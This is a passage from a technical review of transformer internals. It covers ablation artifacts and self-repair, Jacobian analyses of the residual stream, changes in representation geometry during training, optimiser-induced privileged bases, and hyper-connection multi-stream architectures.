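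An altered state's departure from natural ones is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers don't use. It is misleading if it activates a pathway that normal text never activates, because the model can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues proposed a training penalty that keeps altered states closer to natural ones, but *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that the penalty does not single out the misleading departures.

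This problem makes the extreme effect of deleting the first block hard to interpret. Deleting it removes what the block computed about the text and any constant vector that all later blocks depend on. Replacing the block's update with its average update instead would help separate these two effects.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also make up for a deleted part, which makes it look less important than it was. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They also found late MLPs that normally reduce the score of the leading token. If an ablation lowers that score, these MLPs may reduce it less, which offsets part of the drop. The effect occurred in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so models do not need practice with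 missing parts to develop it.

Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this to single attention heads and a broad range of text. Compensation was common but incomplete, and it varied in size between heads. Some of it may come from normalisation alone. If the deleted part makes up 20% of the stream's squared length and is perpendicular to the rest, normalisation makes what remains about 12% stronger.

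Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components do not switch on in response to damage. They had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal from these neurons in steps, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to the value for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). The contribution of a later component to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

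$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma \lambda$$

If $b = 1$ and $\gamma = -2$, the component normally contributes −1, which counts against the correct answer. When an ablation makes the signal neutral, the contribution becomes +1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it appears to compensate for the ablation.

Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal levels also predicted the responses at levels in between fairly well. The study covers only one task and only components whose output weights favour or suppress words related to truth, so it does not show that all compensation works this way. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads that could respond followed the rule.

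A block tends to look more important than it is when removing it gives later layers unfamiliar states, and less important when those layers compensate for the loss. A model may therefore still work without a middle block that it normally uses heavily, or fail when all it has lost is a constant vector.

The two problems affect Csordás and colleagues' results for early blocks more than their results for late ones. When they skipped an early block, later updates changed a great deal. Those changes could reflect normal use of the block's output, a malfunction or compensation, and their measure does not distinguish between these. When they skipped a late block, the updates after it changed little, although the output changed substantially. Strong compensation or a widespread malfunction would have changed those updates more, so the conclusion that late blocks work largely independently is better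 supported than any conclusion about what early blocks compute.

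## Comparing trained, untrained and altered networks

A pattern in a trained model's activations may already be present before training. For example, an MLP with random weights produces outputs that are more alike than its inputs, and the stream's states at nearby layers are similar even when the layers' updates are unrelated. To find out what training adds, researchers can repeat a measurement on the same network with random weights. They can also change the training method or the architecture, train again and compare the results.

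These comparisons suggest that skip connections make late layers preserve small changes, and that training concentrates the model's sensitivity in a few directions. The optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) can make individual coordinates of the stream stand out. Models also train well with several streams instead of one.

### How blocks respond to small changes

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. As a control, they used OLMo's random weights from before training.

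A block adds its update to the stream, so its Jacobian is

$$J = I + R$$

where the identity $I$ comes from the skip connections and $R$ is the block's own response. A small change $v$ in the stream comes out as $v + Rv$, so a longer response can turn the change further.

In Llama, the size of $R$ relative to $J$ falls from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. If the response to a small change is perpendicular to that change on average, this ratio is the sine of the typical angle by which a block turns the change, so the angle falls from about 74 degrees to about 31. Early blocks send most of a small change in new directions, while late blocks mostly keep its direction.

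Fernando and Guitchounts measured self-alignment to check whether late blocks also respond differently. Self-alignment is the overlap between the 64 input directions that a Jacobian amplifies most and the 64 output directions in which those amplified changes appear. It is 1 for a symmetric matrix that stretches and shrinks without turning, and about 0.016 for unrelated directions in Llama. For Llama's full Jacobian, it rises from 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29, but for $R$ alone it stays below about 0.20 at every depth. Late blocks therefore still respond in new directions, but the skip connection outweighs their response.

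| Average self-alignment | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama, trained | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma, trained | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The untrained OLMo already preserves the direction of small changes in its middle and late layers, so this property doesn't require training. Training makes blocks at all depths preserve direction less, especially in the middle. The other two models have no untrained control, so the much lower direction preservation in their early layers could come from their architectures or from their training.

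"Rotation" is a loose term for what early layers do, because a true rotation preserves length and Llama's first few blocks stretch some directions about a million times more than others. Fernando and Guitchounts also point out that about 98% of the Jacobians' eigenvalues come in complex pairs, each of which describes a rotation within a plane combined with stretching or shrinking. This is not evidence of learned rotation, because nearly 99% of the eigenvalues of a random matrix of the same size would be complex (all but about 51 of 4,096), and adding the identity shifts every eigenvalue by 1 without changing that share.

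The calculation also simplifies attention. Each block received only the last token's state, as if it were the only token in the text. Softmax then gives that token a weight of 1, and changing its state cannot change that weight. In real text, a token's attention weight on itself may be small. The Jacobians therefore describe MLPs more accurately than attention layers.

Adjacent blocks in Llama showed no special coordination, unlike the closely matched layers of the small arithmetic model. The directions in which one block's output varied most overlapped with the directions the next block amplified most, but only about as much as random directions would. In OLMo, training raised the overlap for $R$ from the chance level of 0.016 to an average of 0.06, with values up to 0.15 in the middle layers.

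### A bottleneck for small changes

Multiplying the Jacobians of all the blocks shows what happens to a small change on its way through the whole network:

$$P = J_L \cdots J_2 J_1$$

Fernando and Guitchounts measured the effective rank of this product, using squared singular values as weights. Llama's last block alone has an effective rank of about 436, but the full product has an effective rank of 6.7 in Llama and 5.9 in Gemma. In OLMo, the product's effective rank falls from about 326 before training to 42 after it, so training creates much of the bottleneck.

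The drop in OLMo may be larger than these figures show. The products for OLMo and Llama were limited to 512 directions to save computation, so the result for the untrained network could not exceed 512, even if the network treated all 4,096 dimensions equally.

Small differences between directions can accumulate over many blocks. If each of 32 blocks lengthens a change along one direction by 10% and shortens a change along another by 10%, the first ends up about 600 times as long as the second. But eigenvalues alone do not determine how much a matrix stretches. Consider

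$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 1, yet the matrix turns the change $(0, 1)$ into $(5, 1)$. Its off-diagonal 5 adds five times any change in the second coordinate to the first. This entry lowers the effective rank to 1.01, compared with 2 for the identity matrix.

Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether the bottleneck arises from the part of each block's average Jacobian that feeds one direction into another. They used the Schur decomposition to separate this part from the eigenvalues. Removing it raised the effective rank of the product of Llama's Jacobians from 7.1 to 45.4, and the effective rank also rose about sixfold in OLMo and Gemma. Replacing it with random numbers of the same total size raised Llama's effective rank to 216. The bottleneck therefore depends on the particular pattern that training produced. These experiments altered a linear approximation,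 so they do not show how the same changes would affect the working model's predictions.

#### Why more than seven features can survive

Fernando and Guitchounts say that the bottleneck limits how many independent features can pass from the embedding to the output, but an effective rank of about seven does not show this. If the full network stretched seven directions by a factor of 200 and passed the other 4,089 through at their original length, no direction would be lost. The effective rank would still be only about 8, because the seven stretched directions would account for nearly all of the total when the singular values are squared. With unsquared singular values it would be about 1,420.

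The product also describes sensitivity to small changes around a particular state. States that vary in few directions locally can still occupy more dimensions overall, as the points on GPT-2's position helix do. The bottleneck in Llama 3.1 8B is therefore compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that activations in the middle of the same model fill most of the available dimensions. Those activations also depend on information from earlier tokens, which the single-token calculation leaves out.

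A separate experiment shows that the directions of greatest variance are not enough for a model to answer accurately. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) changed the final-layer states of several models as they answered science questions from the SciQ test. Removing the top ten directions from OLMo-2-7B barely changed its accuracy, from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to 15.5%, and keeping only the top fifty gave 30.8%. The experiment ranked directions by variance rather than sensitivity, but it shows that equating a few dominant directions with the information a model uses can be misleading.

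### How geometry changes during training

Li and colleagues also tracked how many dimensions the states occupy as training proceeds. They measured the effective rank of the last token's final-layer state over many passages of web text, again with squared weights, at checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. While the training loss fell almost steadily, the effective rank went through three phases:

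| Phase | Effective rank | Behaviour of the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Warmup" | Falls quickly | Produces repetitive text with little relation to the context |
| "Entropy-seeking" | Rises two- to threefold | Increasingly matches the statistics of short phrases in the training data |
| "Compression-seeking" | Falls again | Gets much better at factual questions |

The same pattern appeared in the intermediate layers examined, so the number of dimensions at a given depth depends partly on how long the model has trained. Someone comparing two models can therefore confuse a difference in architecture with a difference in training stage. The three checkpoints in the Jacobian study are too few to tell whether sensitivity goes through similar phases.

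To measure memorisation, Li and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with those from a simple method that finds the longest matching phrase in the training data. Agreement peaked late in the second phase, then levelled off or fell slightly. Around the same time, accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions began to rise sharply. Accuracy on SciQ improved through both the second and third phases, so the phases do not correspond neatly to memorising and understanding. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mainly correlational.

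The same phases appeared in a much simpler model, which applies one linear map to its input and a second to the result to produce a score for each class. Frequent classes separated first. The representation then expanded as the model's predictions for those classes became more confident. Finally, the rare classes separated, mainly along directions that were already strong, and the effective rank fell.

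The final compression phase disappeared when all classes were equally common, or when there were at least as many dimensions as classes. Language models meet both conditions for compression, because word frequencies are very uneven and the vocabulary is far larger than the number of dimensions in the stream. Replacing the usual loss with squared error also removed the compression, leaving only a steady expansion that levelled off. These controls make a purely architectural explanation less likely.

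The explanation relies partly on strong directions growing in proportion to their strength. Proportional growth alone cannot lower the effective rank, because it multiplies all directions by the same factor and effective rank ignores overall scale. For the rank to fall, the stronger direction must grow at a faster relative rate, as it did late in the simple model's training.

Li and colleagues found that the geometry also changed during three later stages of training in a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Effective rank rose during training on example answers, rose again during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers.

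Reinforcement learning also made the model's attempts less varied. On a set of competition maths problems, the model solved more after 2,400 steps than before when given 16 attempts at each problem, but fewer when given 256. A narrower range of states could explain the reduced variety, but reinforcement learning could also have caused both changes separately. The three stages came from one model's training sequence, so their order may also matter.

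### Why some coordinates stand out

Trained models often have a few residual stream coordinates with extreme values, even though the architecture gives no reason for any single coordinate to be special. Effective rank can't reveal such coordinates, because it stays the same when the stream is rotated. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why they arise in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, they found 20 to 60 such coordinates in a typical layer.

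They measured this with kurtosis, which shows how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of } (x_i - \bar x)^4}{\left(\text{average of } (x_i - \bar x)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ are the coordinates of one token's vector and $\bar x$ is their average. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should roughly follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If one of 1,280 coordinates is 20 and the rest follow a standard normal distribution, the kurtosis is about 74. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3. The extreme values therefore lined up with the model's own coordinates.

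Elhage and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- Layer norm treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions. They trained a model with a form of normalisation that has no such preference, and its kurtosis was at least as high.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, so it might help to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating a finished model's stream, with matching changes to its weights, hardly affected its predictions.
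- In another experiment, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every layer. The extreme coordinates appeared in the vectors the layers received, but not in the stream itself. When each layer had a different rotation, they almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original.

A transformer therefore does not need special coordinates to work well. The main remaining possible cause of them was Adam, the most common type of optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates.

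Suppose the gradient is $(1, 0.01)$. Plain gradient descent moves along that direction, but Adam's first step has nearly the same length in both coordinates, so it moves diagonally. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient has components of about 0.71 and 0.70. Adam then takes equal steps along the new axes, which add up to a step along the original first axis. Changing the coordinates has therefore turned Adam's step by 45 degrees.

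In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus compared two optimisers, which Elhage and colleagues had not done. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent with momentum, which treats all directions alike. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above normal with Adam but stayed about normal with gradient descent, although gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the effect in this small model, and it fits the earlier tests on the larger one.

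The optimiser may explain why large values line up with coordinates, but not why they become large. The massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied seem to help attention heads that have nothing useful to attend to. A large vector spread over many coordinates could in principle serve the same purpose.

*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) reports a related effect in image-compression networks. The optimiser SOAP, which rotates the gradients before scaling them, produced fewer extreme coordinates than Adam. Optimisers can also change properties that do not depend on coordinates, such as effective rank. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), the average effective rank across the layers of GPT-2 Medium was about 5% higher with the Muon optimiser than with Adam (29.7 versus 28.3).

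Any analysis that treats coordinates as meaningful units may therefore partly measure the optimiser's effects. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped the stream's coordinates by how strongly their activations correlated. Before training, these groups already accounted for more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same size in all 32 layers of OLMo. During training, blocks also developed a tendency to amplify coordinates that linked several groups. This tendency was detectable in none of the 32 layers before training, 14 partway through and 24 at the end. Repeating the analysis after a random rotation of the stream would show whether the effect depends on the original coordinates.

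### Replacing one stream with several

Researchers can also change the residual stream itself. Hyper-connections replace it with several parallel streams, usually four, each as wide as the original. The standard design starts with a copy of the embedding in each stream. At every sublayer, the model then combines the streams into one input, runs the sublayer as usual and distributes the output among the streams. If the rows of $X$ are the streams, the update is

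$$X' = HX + w\, F(r^\top X)^\top$$

The read weights $r$ determine how much each stream contributes to the input of the sublayer $F$. The write weights $w$ determine how much of the output each stream receives, and the matrix $H$ mixes the streams directly. The model computes all of these from its current state. With one stream and every weight equal to 1, the model is an ordinary transformer.

The mixing can make training unstable because its effects multiply with depth. If every mixing matrix makes the streams 10% larger, they are about 300 times as large after 60 sublayers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found amplification of up to about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. It solved this by requiring the entries of $H$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1. Mixing can then move content between streams but leaves their average unchanged. For example, two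 streams with values 10 and 2 might become 9.2 and 2.8, which still sum to 12. Large models now use this version, including those described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

#### Which part helps

*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that constrained mixing did little after the first layers. The mixing matrices stayed close to the identity, so each stream mostly kept its own content. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) reported the same in a larger model with 0.75 billion parameters.

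In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) changed one part of the design at a time in language models with 15 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for each token.

| Streams | Mixing between streams | Read weights | Write weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Fixed | Fixed | 1.678 |
| 4 | Constrained | Learned | Learned | 1.659 |
| 4 | None | Learned | Learned | 1.660 |
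| 4 | None | Fixed | Learned | 1.676 |
| 4 | None | Learned | Fixed | 1.678 |
| 4 | Constrained | Fixed | Fixed | 1.678 |
| 4 | Unconstrained | Fixed | Fixed | 1.660 |

Extra streams help only if the model can choose both where to read and where to write, or can mix the streams without constraints. This also explains why Xie and colleagues attributed most of the benefit to mixing. They added unconstrained mixing first, and it accounted for 0.022 of the total improvement of 0.027, leaving little for learned read and write weights to add.

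The benefit persisted in models with 30 billion parameters. Four streams with constrained mixing lowered the loss from 1.579 to 1.561 and raised the average score on 14 tests from 59.3 to 62.9. Removing the mixing gave the same loss and almost the same score.

#### Features concentrate in one stream at a time

All the streams start out the same, so nothing in the design assigns them different roles. Alimaskina and colleagues studied a model with four streams, 12 layers and about 120 million parameters, and found that one stream soon provided most of each sublayer's input and received most of its output. Its vectors also grew much longer than those in the other streams. The researchers suggest that a small early advantage reinforces itself, because a stream with longer vectors contributes more to later inputs and the model keeps writing to it.

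Features were located by training crosscoders on the four streams at every second layer and assigning each feature to the stream where its decoder vector was longest. Most features belonged to one stream in the earliest layers and to a different one from layer 4 onwards.

This way of counting can exaggerate how concentrated the features are in one stream. A feature with decoder lengths of 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 counts entirely towards the first stream, although all four represent it almost equally. A stream with longer vectors also tends to need longer decoder vectors, so the feature counts are not independent evidence of the imbalance in length. The model also concentrates its reading and writing in one stream, which is more direct evidence that it relies mainly on that stream.

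The imbalance was weaker with 16 streams, though the model still used them unevenly. The imbalance also depends on how the streams start. When Alimaskina and colleagues gave each stream a slightly different learned scaling of the embedding, the streams' lengths became more even and the model's predictions improved.

Removing streams gives less extreme results. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, set pairs of streams to zero at one layer, and then restored one stream of each pair. Restoring a single stream undid 58% to 84% of the change in predictions, averaged over layers. Some streams mattered more than others, but in every pair, either stream could replace much of what the other provided.

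This redundancy may arise partly because every stream serves the same prediction. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) used some streams of a text-search model to match exact words and others to match meanings, which improved the search results. Streams with the same task remained very similar, while streams with different tasks diverged only in the last layers. The similarity in earlier layers may be partly left over from the model's starting point, because they began with a pretrained single-stream network and copied its stream into each new one.

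### Do layers need a single shared space?

The success of hyper-connections shows that a transformer does not need a single running sum. But the streams are less separate than they seem. Without mixing, the input to sublayer $j$ is

$$u_j = (r_j \cdot \mathbf{1})\, h_0 + \sum_{k<j} (r_j \cdot w_k)\, o_k$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones and $o_k$ is the output of an earlier sublayer. This is still a weighted sum of vectors in one space. The extra streams let each sublayer give earlier outputs different weights.

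Suppose a sublayer writes its output to two streams with weights 1 and 0.2. A later sublayer receives that output at full strength if it reads only the first stream, and at a fifth of full strength if it reads only the second. In an ordinary transformer, every later sublayer receives the whole sum and has to filter out what it doesn't use with its own weight matrices. The gain from learned read and write weights suggests that sharing one sum hurts performance. Even with separate streams, though, every sublayer has to use directions that other sublayers wrote.

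*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) separated attention from MLPs more strictly. Attention layers write only to one stream and MLPs only to another. Both can use the sum of the two streams, except that attention takes its values only from the attention stream. An MLP's output can therefore influence where later heads attend, but no head can copy that output to another token.

This separation raised the loss by only about 3%, from 2.58 to 2.67. The model had six layers and fewer than 30 million parameters, and it trained for a single pass over school materials, so the increase might be greater in a larger model. Long calculations in particular may depend on attention moving the results of one MLP to another token.

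Together, these experiments suggest that a single stream is a convenience and that a common set of directions matters more. None of them directly tests whether common directions matter, because in both designs the MLPs read sums that include both attention and MLP outputs. A direct test would also keep the streams separate when layers read them, with different input weights for each stream, and compare the loss with that of an ordinary model with the same number of parameters.
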